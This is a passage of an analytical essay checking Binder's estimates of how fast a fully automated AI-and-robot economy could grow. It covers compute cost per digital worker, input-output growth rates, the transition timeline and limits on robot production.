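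Binder's calculation also assumes that the server runs at its full rated speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) assumes that chips running AI models reach only 5% to 30% of their rated speed. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, the GPU in Binder's server, for running models, and that together they performed about 10^25 operations a day. That is 0.24 PFLOP/s per chip, or 1.9 PFLOP/s for an eight-chip server.

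At that speed and one PFLOP/s per brain, the server replaces about eight workers instead of 130, and its payback period rises from 17 days to ten months. It could still replace itself, but not if matching a brain took more than about 4 PFLOP/s, which is well within Carlsmith's range.

### Counting words instead of operations

We can avoid the brain estimate by comparing how much text people and AI systems process. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If GPT-5's tokens were worth as much as a person's, it would match 80 million people.

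On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million digital workers. Combining this estimate with one from another approach, Epoch AI arrives at 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers may be worth less than human workers.

Dividing 7 million workers among 60,000 eight-chip servers gives 117 per server, with an interval from 7 to 5,000. These workers work eight hours every day of the year, so the central figure equals about 170 workers at 2,000 hours a year, close to Binder's 130. The agreement is a coincidence, because Epoch's servers do about a sixteenth as much computing as Binder's, while each of Epoch's workers needs about a twentieth as much computing.

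(The article also applies the brain method to OpenAI's chips and gets 100,000 workers, which it describes as 500 times smaller than its own estimate. Dividing 7 million by 100,000 gives 70.)

The 7 million workers can do only the tasks that GPT-5 could already perform, so they could not replace 7 million employees. OpenAI's revenue also suggests this. At $70,000 each, the workers' output would be worth $490 billion a year, but OpenAI's annualised revenue in early 2026 was about $25 billion, according to the 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026). That is less than $3,600 per supposed worker.

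The computing needed per worker-equivalent also changes over time. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that the number of AI systems a given set of chips can run often grows more than tenfold a year if their abilities stay the same. But that number may fall when developers introduce larger models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the recent progress on advanced tests has required more expensive models. An estimate that combines the newest model's abilities with an older model's running cost therefore underestimates the cost of AI workers.

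### What AI work costs today

At current prices, AI appears to be much cheaper than people on tasks it can complete. In Epoch AI's example, a software engineer might charge $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging, while GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 for the same task at $10 per million output tokens.

The yearly cost of an AI worker depends mainly on how many tokens it uses. 01.me assumes about 57.6 million a month, which is what a model would produce by writing 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. The table compares this with the two approaches in Epoch's article, using the same price and 250 working days a year.

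| Basis for the estimate | Tokens per worker-equivalent per year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 60 million | $600 |
| GPT-5's use on software tasks | 200 million to 2 billion | $2,000 to $20,000 |
| 100 tokens a second during working hours | 690 million | $6,900 |

All these costs are far below a $70,000 salary, but they differ by a factor of more than 30. The post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* says that the number of tokens needed per unit of useful work is poorly measured.

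Token prices also leave out the cost of failures. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* argues that a cheap model may need more attempts and more human review, so buyers should compare the full cost of a successful result. Suppose an AI system charges $5 to attempt a task that would take an $80-an-hour engineer one hour. If it succeeds half the time and the engineer spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, a successful result costs $50 on average, including $40 for the engineer's time. The saving is 38%, compared with 94% if every attempt succeeded and needed no checking. In a fully automated economy AI would also do the checking, but we can't infer from today's prices how much computing reliable checking would take.

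Binder acknowledges that the AI labour in an industrial explosion is hard to price because it doesn't exist yet. As evidence that it would be cheap, he cites transcription, routine translation and short computer programs, where AI is usually far cheaper than people. He adds that even if the first AI able to do any job cost as much as a human worker, its cost would fall to a fraction of that within a year. Falling AI prices support this second claim, but the examples are weaker evidence. Employers use AI first where it is cheapest, so these tasks are a poor guide to the cost of automating the hardest parts of a job.

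### The $2 chip that earns $20 or $200

80,000 Hours imagines a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker. It argues that such a chip could earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and that these profits would attract trillions of dollars of investment in chips.

The example again compares a chip's rent with the hourly rate of the person it replaces. Binder's rent of $2.50 an hour for 80% of the time averages $2 for every hour of the year, while $20 and $200 are plausible rates for the person. With Binder's figures of $53,000 in capital and $7,900 a year in running costs per chip, the payback period would be nearly four months at $20 an hour and 11 days at $200.

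AI companies earn much less than that now. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI's gross margin on GPT-5, after paying for computing, was about 30%. Each $2 of computing therefore brought in about $2.86. If one company owned the chips and collected all this revenue, a chip would take about three years to pay for itself, not counting the cost of salaries and research.

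Competition helps to explain why customers keep so much of the benefit. Data from the corporate spending platform Ramp show that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September (Fortune, 2026). Part of the fall may reflect a switch to cheaper models, since the most advanced models' share of usage dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Such switching still limits what companies can charge for their best models, because customers will leave if the price difference is too large.

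So far, revenue has risen despite falling prices. According to 80,000 Hours, leading AI companies have increased their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, so revenue per unit of computing power has risen slightly. The article explains that a few companies stay far enough ahead of their competitors to charge high prices, and that AI is still a small part of the economy and has many uses left to expand into.

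As with robots, however, each additional AI worker adds less output unless the things it works with multiply too. Suppose knowledge work initially receives a third of all income and everything else in the economy stays fixed. The table shows how many times larger the knowledge workforce (people and AI) must become before another chip earns only $2 an hour.

| Elasticity of substitution between knowledge work and other inputs | Starting at $20 an hour | Starting at $200 an hour |
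|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 15 times |

If knowledge work is a poor substitute for machines and physical labour, the margin could disappear after only a few doublings. 80,000 Hours also argues, without giving numbers, that AI expansion would stall without robots once everyone has "100 PhDs checking every tiny decision," because another chip would then earn less than it costs to produce.

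Additional chips would stay useful if robots and factories multiplied along with them. Even then, a chip wouldn't keep earning $20 or $200 an hour. If chips gave a higher return than factories, investors would buy more chips and fewer factories until the returns were equal.

We can estimate the price at that point for Binder's economy, growing at 0.79 per year. By the fixed-life formula from the section on depreciation, a server that lasts five years must earn $342,000 a year after running costs. Adding the $63,000 of running costs and dividing by eight chips and 8,760 hours gives about $5.80 per chip-hour. This is almost three times today's $2, but with 130 workers per server, the total comes to only $3,100 a year per worker-equivalent.

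At this price the server pays for itself in 15 months. But we used the economy's growth rate to calculate the price, so we can't use the payback period to find that rate. Finding the growth rate requires data on all the industries that supply the servers, robots and factories.

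## Calculating the growth rate from input-output tables

A steel mill needs electricity, ore and machinery, and the firms that supply them need steel. Economists calculate how fast all these industries can grow together using input-output tables, which show what each industry in a country buys from every other.

Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945, according to Binder, he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. US military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which a network of industries can expand.

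### What the tables record

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into input-output tables. The latest set covers 2017. Each column lists what an industry uses to make a dollar's worth of output, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds.

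In a steadily growing economy that consumes nothing, each industry's output has three uses:

output = inputs that other industries use up + replacement of worn capital + new capital

To write this for many industries at once, let x be the list of their yearly outputs. Three tables describe the recipes, all per dollar of an industry's yearly output:

- U gives the products that the industry uses up.
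- B gives the products that it holds as capital.
- D gives the products that replace its worn capital each year.

If every industry grows at the same rate g, new capital each year is g times the existing stock, so:

x = Ux + Dx + gBx

The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which some mix of industries can satisfy this equation.

### Two industries by hand

Suppose an economy has only machine makers and energy producers, with free labour. All figures are invented.

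| Per $1 of yearly output | Machine makers | Energy producers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used up | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Machines held as capital | $1 | $4 |

Machines lose 10% of their value a year. Suppose machine makers produce $4 of machines a year, using $0.80 of energy. Energy producers then have to produce $1 of energy a year, because they use $0.20 of it themselves. Each industry holds $4 of machines, for a total of $8.

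All $4 of new machines go into replacing and expanding that $8 of capital:

g + δ = $4 per year / $8 = 0.50 per year

g = 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 per year

The economy doubles in 1.7 years.

This is an eigenvalue problem. Building the $8 of capital from scratch takes $8 of machines and $2 of energy, counting what the energy producers use themselves. Both amounts are twice the yearly output, which is $4 of machines and $1 of energy. Because the calculation multiplies both outputs by the same number, the list of outputs is an eigenvector, and the multiplier, 2, is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is in years, and it is the payback period of the whole system.

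For hundreds of industries, a computer looks for the list with the same property. With I as the matrix that leaves a list unchanged, the balance becomes:

(I − U − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x

The largest eigenvalue of the matrix on the left is 1/g. *The AI industrial explosion* uses the Perron-Frobenius theorem, which implies that the outputs in the corresponding eigenvector are all positive, so an economy could produce them.

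Prices show why no other mix grows faster. Suppose energy became two and a half times as expensive. Energy producers would then earn $2.50 for output that used to earn $1. They would spend $0.50 of it on energy and keep $2.00, which is 50% of their $4 of machines. Machine makers would spend $0.50 of every dollar on energy and keep $0.50, which is 50% of their $1 of machines. After wear, both industries would earn 40% a year. Any mix of the two could therefore add at most 40% a year to the value of its capital, so the whole mix can't grow faster than that.

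### Which industries drop out

The next example adds hotels, which use $0.10 of energy and $5 of equipment per dollar of yearly output. In a year, the economy produces $100 of machines, $50 of energy and $100 of hotel stays, and households use $10 of the energy. Value added is $210 and total capital is $800, so the output-capital ratio is 0.26. After subtracting depreciation, the growth rate would be 0.16 per year and the doubling time 4.3 years.

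But neither machine makers nor energy producers need hotels. An economy growing as fast as possible would build no more of them, and its growth rate would approach 0.40 as before. Existing hotels could stay open, but they would soon be a negligible part of the economy.

This answers the earlier question of which capital to count. An industry's capital counts if the industry helps make more capital, either directly or through its customers. The average ratio for a whole economy also includes a great deal of capital in industries that don't.

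### Binder's data

*The AI industrial explosion* applies this method to 398 US industries. About $27 trillion of the capital is private equipment and structures. Binder adds $4.9 trillion of highways and streets, $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems and $0.7 trillion of public electric utilities, and assigns each to the industries that rely on it.

The capital statistics are much coarser than the data on trade between industries. They cover about 70 groups, so each of the 398 industries is assigned its group's ratio of capital to output. A separate table divides the capital into about 60 types, such as trucks or warehouses, and Binder matches each type to the industry that makes it.

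To replace workers, he adds two industries to the tables, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres and rents out computing. The robot industry's recipe blends machinery (40%), electronics (30%), motor vehicles (20%) and electrical equipment (10%), and its factories resemble car plants. A $30,000 robot replaces about four workers who earn $70,000 each, so a firm needs about 10 cents of robots to replace each dollar of yearly physical labour. Replacing any labour, physical or not, also requires about 5 cents of data-centre capital per dollar.

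Output also depends on how many hours a plant runs. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce at full capacity within their existing shifts, and how much they could produce in a national emergency with no limits on hours. The emergency figure still allows for maintenance and cooling. When a plant produces more with the same equipment, Binder reduces its capital per dollar of output but keeps its other inputs per dollar the same, because a tonne of steel takes the same amount of ore however many hours the plant runs.

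### The growth rates

The table gives Binder's annual growth rates when everything is reinvested. They come from his revision of 9 May 2026, in which more realistic figures for robots and computing moderately lowered the results. The last two columns start from the central costs and allow for more expensive mining and energy, and for construction delays.

| Use of equipment | Free labour | Machine labour priced in | Robots and computing need ten times the capital | After mining, energy and delays | Doubling time (years) |
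|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| 168 hours a week, no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

With free labour and today's running hours, the economy grows at 0.61 per year. Paying for robots and computing lowers this to 0.56, and running plants at emergency levels raises it to 0.79. Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the last two rows, which gives 0.59 to 0.95 per year after the remaining deductions. His headline estimate of about one doubling a year falls within that range. Growth would be slower if people consumed part of the output, as in the earlier Ramsey calculations.

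The bottom row is the least certain. The Census survey covers only manufacturing, so Binder uses other statistics on capacity and working hours for mining, power and construction. Construction now runs about 40 hours a week, but the theoretical maximum assumes that its equipment could run for all 168. This assumption matters because construction is the largest industry in the fast-growing economy.

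### What a fast-growing economy produces

The mix of industries that can grow fastest is very different from today's.

| Industry | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | | 1.4% |
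| Data centres | | 0.5% |

These shares use today's prices, which would change as the economy shifted towards heavy industry. In the two-industry example, energy had to become two and a half times as expensive before both industries earned the same return.

The mix also determines which jobs machines have to do. The fifth part of *The AI industrial explosion* points out that this economy doesn't need waiters, doctors, teachers or lawyers, but does need construction workers, machinists and assemblers. Weighted by the number of people who do them, more than half of the tasks in these occupations either become unnecessary or could be done remotely. Another 6% involve operating machines such as cranes, 8% involve inspecting or measuring, and 33% need movement and dexterity.

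About half of the manual work is in factories, where Binder thinks automation is easiest. Maintenance and repair, which makes up 18% of the manual work, is harder to automate because breakdowns vary and often happen in cramped places. He hasn't assessed which individual construction tasks machines could do. Reaching these growth rates therefore requires AI to replace electricians and repair crews, but not every human service.

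### Ten times the cost of robots and computing

Binder's tenfold test assumes a $300,000 robot and ten times as much computing per worker. That robot price is close to what humanoid robots cost now, so the test isn't extreme. Under these assumptions, the doubling time at emergency utilisation rises from about ten and a half months to a year and a half.

Binder's claim, mentioned earlier, that a tenfold increase would hardly affect growth seems too strong, since the increase makes the doubling time 70% longer. Growth would still be more than ten times as fast as it is now, which is probably the comparison he has in mind.

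We can reproduce the result with the simple formula. At emergency utilisation with free labour, the growth rate of 0.85 plus 8% depreciation gives an output-capital ratio of 0.93, or about $1.08 of capital per dollar of yearly output. If labour is half of output and all of it is physical, robots and computing add 15 cents for each dollar of labour, or 7.5 cents per dollar of output. Multiplying this by ten adds 75 cents:

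g = 1 / (1.08 + 0.75) − 0.08 = 0.47 per year

This is very close to Binder's 0.46. Robots and computing rise from about 7% of all capital to 41%, so a further increase in their cost would slow growth much more than the first increase did.

### Other countries

The United States might have an unusually favourable industrial structure, so *The AI industrial explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 2018 data on 45 industries. Germany has the slowest growth rate, at 0.39 per year, and Japan's is 0.50. Among the 16 countries whose figures Binder considers reliable, France has the fastest, at 0.68, and the average is 0.54, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.3 years.

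He excludes Ireland (1.14) because multinational firms report profits there that they earned with capital elsewhere, and the United Kingdom (0.92) because of a problem in its capital data. Excluding them lowers the average, so it doesn't make his conclusion look stronger.

The US rate in this comparison is 0.54, the same as the average but below the 0.61 from the detailed tables. Binder attributes the gap to the broader industry categories, which combine firms that need a lot of capital with firms that need little. A version with 71 industries, which he uses to study the transition, gives 0.57. Using more detailed industries seems to raise the calculated growth rate, though the international comparison also uses different capital data.

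The similar results across countries make it unlikely that a peculiarity of the US tables explains the fast growth. But comparing countries can't test the assumptions made for all of them, above all that machines can do the work with no equipment beyond what Binder adds for them. Binder found no reliable data for China but expects it to grow somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour.

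### Why older production methods grow faster

Part 3 of Binder's series calculates the growth rate from earlier US tables. With free labour, an economy using the methods of 1947 could grow more than twice as fast as one using those of 2017. As firms replaced workers with machinery over those seventy years, output per worker rose but output per dollar of capital fell. Once workers are cheap to make, only output per dollar of capital matters for growth.

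Two hypothetical steel mills with the same output show the trade-off. The old mill has $10 million of equipment and 50 workers, and the modern one has $20 million of equipment and five workers. Interest and wear cost 10% of the equipment's value each year.

| | Old mill | Modern mill |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of equipment | $1 million | $2 million |
| Yearly wages at $70,000 | $3.5 million | $0.35 million |
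| Total yearly cost with people | $4.5 million | $2.35 million |
| Capital with machine workers at $11,000 each | $10.6 million | $20.1 million |

The modern mill costs about half as much to run as the old one when the workers are human. But if machines do the work, at Binder's central costs for robots and computing, the old mill needs about half as much capital for the same output, so a fast-growing economy should build the old one.

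An automated economy can't use only the methods of 1947, because nobody made robots or AI chips then. Binder therefore lets a computer choose the best method for each product from those used in 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Robots and computing always use 2017 methods. A product made with one year's methods can be used in production with another year's methods only if it has changed little enough to compare, which he judges to be true of 97 of the 398 industries. Construction isn't one of them, so a 1972 smelter that needs a new building must use 1972 construction methods.

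The computer mostly picks the oldest methods for heavy industrial materials and those of 1987 for machinery.

### From one doubling a year to two or three

Part 3 makes four other changes to today's methods. It starts from a growth rate of 0.68 per year, which assumes emergency utilisation and the fast construction times described earlier. The table gives Binder's confidence in each change.

| Change | Reason | Binder's view |
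|---|---|---|
| Remove what exists only for people | Machines need no offices, payroll services or driver's cabs | The change he is most confident in |
| Manage every plant better | The best plants get more from the same inputs | More uncertain |
| Build cheaper, shorter-lived equipment | Durability matters less in a fast-growing economy | A 10% saving is probably conservative, but larger ones may not be achievable |
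| Use more labour and less equipment | Machine workers cost roughly 8% of today's wages | Possibly a large effect, but the numbers "should not be taken too seriously" |
| Choose among historical methods | Older methods need less capital | Stronger for goods measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours than for goods compared by inflation-adjusted sales |

Removing everything that exists only for people raises the growth rate to 0.88. Adding the next three changes raises it to the range reported earlier, 1.28 to 1.41, depending on how much cheaper equipment can become.

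The historical methods replace the general estimate of how far labour can substitute for equipment. If only the most comparable goods can be made with these methods, and the economy also does without offices and similar expenses, growth reaches 1.12 per year. If all 97 industries can use them, management is better and equipment is cheaper, growth reaches 1.69 to 1.84 per year.

Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, or doubling times of eight to four months. The lower end has reasonable support, because the 1.12 estimate relies on his most secure change and on methods that real factories once used. The upper end requires nearly every change to work at once. He also hasn't recalculated the effects of depletion for these methods.

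Binder's estimate for management is much smaller than the one in Forethought's note, which divided the doubling time by two to four. In US manufacturing, a plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the variation comes from things AI could plausibly change, such as management practices and research. He assumes that half of the improvement only saves labour, which hardly matters when labour is cheap. Nobody has measured that split directly, so he also tests the extremes.

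### Fixed recipes and dollar values

Leontief's steel projection is good evidence that recipes change slowly over five years of ordinary growth, but weaker evidence that they would do so in an economy where machinery's share of output rises sixteenfold. Firms would probably adapt their methods in ways that speed up growth, as Part 3 assumes. But some plants may need extensive redesign before robots can run them, and the robot prices don't include that cost. Binder himself calls the economy with unchanged methods "very naive" in the fifth part.

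Using dollars instead of physical units need not distort the growth rate. Suppose the price of energy doubles in the two-industry example, but each industry still needs the same physical inputs per unit of output. Machine makers now use $0.40 of energy per dollar of output, but energy producers need only $2 of machines per dollar of output, because each unit of energy sells for twice as much. The two changes cancel, and the growth rate is still 0.40.

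The cancellation fails when one industry sells very different products. If a data centre buys advanced chips, the table treats each dollar spent on them as a dollar spent on average semiconductors. The model would then overstate the resources needed to produce the chips if their profit margin is high, and understate them if the chip factory is unusually expensive.

The coarse capital data create a similar problem. If the makers of machine tools need more equipment than the rest of their group, the model overestimates growth, because a fast-growing economy depends heavily on machine tools. In the two-industry example, raising the energy producers' capital from $4 to $5 per dollar of output lowers the growth rate from 0.40 to 0.34.

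The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, so it assumes that American methods could produce everything the country now imports. Its capital includes only equipment and structures, not the stocks of materials and half-finished goods that firms also have to expand as they grow. Part 3's detailed delays partly account for these stocks by including the time materials spend in production and transport.

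Binder published the study as a series of online posts, apparently without formal peer review. He thanks several colleagues for comments and says he wrote the appendices, which contain most of the method, with heavy help from AI. Many of his results can be derived from his other results using the simple formulas in the previous sections, which makes a large arithmetic error less likely. This check would not catch a mistake in the tables, such as capital assigned to the wrong industry. To rule that out, another researcher would have to rebuild the tables from the government data.

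### Could advanced chips hold everything back?

Some readers of Binder's first post thought advanced chips would be the main obstacle. One commenter doubted that factories could double their output of the most advanced chips every year with current technology, because the industry is extremely complex and takes a long time to expand. Another suggested that production of older chips might be much easier to expand than production of those that need extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the smallest circuits.

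Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that his calculation describes an economy already arranged to grow quickly. Chips are a small share of its capital even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and a larger chip industry can make up for long delays. But he had not studied the question in detail and accepted that one of his broader industries could hide a bottleneck. He also agreed that growth could slow considerably if AI needed a thousand times more computing than he assumed, though he expected that to be temporary.

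The delay formula supports his reply for steady growth. Semiconductors make up about half of data-centre capital and roughly 1% of all capital in his economy. If buyers had to pay for these chips three years before using them, the economy's growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.72, adding about a month to the doubling time. At the lower growth rate, the delay would multiply the effective cost of the chips by almost nine. If robots and computing needed ten times the capital, the same delay would reduce growth from about 0.47 to 0.40.

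This answers only part of the objection. The calculation assumes that the chip industry is already the right size and can keep expanding once its owners have paid for the equipment. If only one supplier makes an essential machine and can't double its output, higher spending elsewhere doesn't help. An input-output table can't show such a bottleneck, because it adds that supplier's sales to those of many other firms.

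### A check with solar panels

The growth rates can be tested using energy instead of dollars. In the fourth part of *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder calculates a payback time for each industry, the time its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. No economy that depends on an industry can grow faster than that industry's payback time allows.

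The energy producers in the two-industry example have a payback time of one year. Making the $4 of machines needed for each dollar of their yearly output takes $0.80 of energy, and supplying that energy takes another $0.20. If all the energy went into expanding energy production, energy production could grow at 1.0 per year before wear. The whole economy grows at only 0.50 because half of the energy goes into making machines for the machine makers.

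Solar panels have a similar payback time. A discussion of Forethought's note uses a figure of about a year for current panels, and the studies that Shulman cites give about eight months for thin-film panels in very sunny places. If we ignore wear, as the table does, the share of energy that goes into new panels in an economy that runs entirely on solar power is the growth rate multiplied by the payback time.

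| Growth rate (per year) | Share of energy for new panels, one-year payback | Share with eight-month payback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 59% | 39% |
| 0.79 | 79% | 53% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 67% |
| 1.28 | impossible | 85% |
| 2.0 | impossible | impossible |

At a growth rate of 0.59 per year and an energy payback time of one year, 41% of the energy is left for steel, cement, machinery and everything else. That may be enough, but the 21% left at a growth rate of 0.79 looks doubtful. Binder estimates a growth rate of 0.68 for an economy powered by solar panels without batteries, using projected costs for 2030. His model treats the panels as ordinary electronics, which probably understates the energy needed to refine their silicon.

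The payback times may also be too short for this purpose. Analysts usually count a panel's electricity as the fuel a power station would have burned to generate it, which often contains about three times as much energy. This is reasonable for electric motors, which waste far less energy than engines, but it overstates the savings from electric furnaces, where each unit of electricity replaces much less fuel.

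Solar power at today's energy payback times is therefore compatible with the lower end of Binder's first estimates, but not with most of the range of 1 to 2 per year in Part 3. Reaching those rates would require other energy sources or panels that take less time to generate the energy used to make them. One participant in the Forethought discussion sees no physical reason why payback should take a year, and cites duckweed, a floating plant that runs on sunlight and doubles within days.

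## When the first doubling comes and how long the rate lasts

An economy that can double every year won't necessarily double in the first year after machines become able to do every job. The growth rates in the previous sections apply to an automated sector that already has robots, factories and the right mix of industries. At the start it has almost none of these, and most of today's economy makes things that don't help build them.

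### Starting from almost nothing

Suppose investors put a fixed share i of national output Y into a new sector where machines do all the work. The sector also reinvests everything it earns, so its capital K grows at rate g on its own and gains iY a year from outside:

dK/dt = gK + iY

If K is zero at the start and the rest of the economy stays the same size, the solution is:

K = (iY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

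Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the whole economy does today. Let κ be the capital-output ratio, or 1/A. K then has to reach κY, which gives:

t = ln(1 + gκ/i) / g

With g = 0.6 per year and κ = 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years if i = 13% and 12.5 years if i = 0.1%. Binder gives "about five" and "about twelve" years, which match these results within rounding. The US puts 13% of its GDP into structures, equipment and housing, so this share is close to the most that investors could redirect without cutting consumption.

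| Growth rate g (per year) | First doubling, i = 13% | i = 1.3% | i = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.9 years | 14 years | 23 years |
| 0.6 | 4.5 years | 8.2 years | 12.5 years |
| 1.0 | 3.2 years | 5.4 years | 8.0 years |

At g = 0.6, investing a tenth as much delays the first doubling by a little less than four years, because a sector that starts ten times smaller needs 3.3 more doublings to catch up. The long-run growth rate stays the same. Later doublings take less time than the first. With i = 13%, the second doubling of total output takes 1.8 years and the third takes 1.4, approaching the 1.2 years that g = 0.6 implies.

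The formula optimistically assumes that investors redirect the whole 13%, which would leave nothing to replace worn-out equipment in the rest of the economy, which would then shrink. But its κ of 3 is too high for an automated sector, because it is today's ratio and includes a lot of housing. An automated sector that grows at 0.6 per year and loses 8% of its capital to wear needs only about $1.50 of capital per dollar of output. With that figure, the new sector matches today's output after 3.4 years, though it produces mostly machinery and metals instead of what people buy now.

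Better production methods help less at the start than later. The third part of *The AI industrial explosion* gives 1 to 2 per year for adapted methods, but even at that rate, the first doubling takes two to three years according to the formula.

### Changing what the economy makes

Binder also modelled the transition in more detail, using the 2017 US input-output tables grouped into 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at each moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and what to build next. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. Household consumption and foreign trade stay as they are today, and all remaining output goes into reaching the fastest-growing mix of industries.

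The planner's final goal makes little difference. According to the turnpike theorem, a planner with enough time should move to the fastest-growing mix, stay there for most of the period, and switch to the goods it wants only near the end, much as a driver on a long trip detours to reach the motorway.

Industries grow at such different speeds in this model that the economy has no single doubling date. Machinery and metals double within months, because the United States now makes very little of them compared with what rapid growth needs. Energy takes the longest, because it is already a large industry and power stations need a great deal of capital. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

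| Years until energy output reaches | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | Long-run growth rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current running hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 0.57 |
| Machine labour priced in, current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 0.53 |
| Machine labour priced in, emergency hours | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 0.71 |

By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached its long-run growth rate. In the last row, it takes 1.1 years to grow from four to eight times its initial size, compared with 1.0 years at a steady growth rate of 0.71 per year.

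Running plants around the clock brings the first doubling forward by almost two years. The higher growth rate explains only part of this, because raising g from 0.53 to 0.71 in the start-up formula saves less than one year. The rest probably comes from existing power stations, steel mills and machine shops, which can produce more from the first day.

These times assume that new equipment starts work immediately. The next table adds an average delay between investment and production, and a limit on the share of GDP that people save. Plants run at emergency hours throughout, and consumption never falls below today's level.

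| Limit on saving | Years to double energy, no delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay | Years to quadruple energy, half-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 50% of GDP | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% of GDP | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 8.5 |

Delays postpone the first doubling more than low saving does. A half-year delay adds 1.7 years, while limiting saving to half of GDP adds about ten weeks. Saving more than about 70% of GDP hardly helps, because the industries that make capital goods can't use the extra money until they have grown. Without delays, energy output would double in less than six years even if people consumed 80% of GDP.

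Letting the planner dismantle existing buildings and equipment and reuse the parts wouldn't help much either, saving a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but they are mostly houses, shops, offices and other things a fast-growing economy has too many of. People are still using most of these assets, and a house is a poor source of parts for a factory.

The model is closer to a best case than a forecast. Its planner knows exactly what to build, and its economy can make working robots from the first day, whereas real firms would first have to design factories and learn to run them. But growth could also be faster than in the model, because the economy may already have shifted towards robots and capital goods by the time AI can do every job. Binder's own estimate, in round figures, is that electricity generation would take four years to double and two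 more to double again.

Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers during those years, so physical goods would become more expensive at first. Factories might employ more people than before until the boom ended.

Forethought describes how output could rise before robots are common. AI systems would direct human workers through phones or headsets, producing the sixfold gain from better workers and firms mentioned earlier. Office workers displaced by AI could also double the manual workforce, and Forethought rounds the combined effect to about tenfold. That seems too high for any short period, because all these workers would share today's equipment. With an exponent of two thirds on labour, as in the earlier examples, doubling the workforce raises output by 59% instead of 100%. The gain would happen only once, so it could bring the first doubling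 forward without changing the growth rate that follows.

### How many robots the world could build

In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. For comparison, Denain and Rivière (2026) base their estimate on parts and factories in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI. They estimate that manufacturers produced only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but they don't trust that trend because most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity.

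Past surges in demand give a first estimate of how quickly robot production could grow. American output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before wartime mobilisation and by 2.8 a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. A similar increase would make production of established types of robot, such as robotic arms and drones, double every 10 to 16 months. That range doesn't cover humanoids, which have almost no production history.

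Their second method is to find the part that would run out first. This is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that reduces speed to increase turning force. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so even if every one went into humanoids, supply would run out at 500,000 robots a year. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think supply could grow 10 to 30 times after a surge in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

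Building the factories also takes time. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is no constraint, but usually two years or more in Western countries.

For a surge in demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière judge these yearly production rates for humanoids at the end of 2030:

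- 1.5 to 3 million is clearly achievable
- 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer supply expands aggressively and several waves of factories finish on time
- more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well

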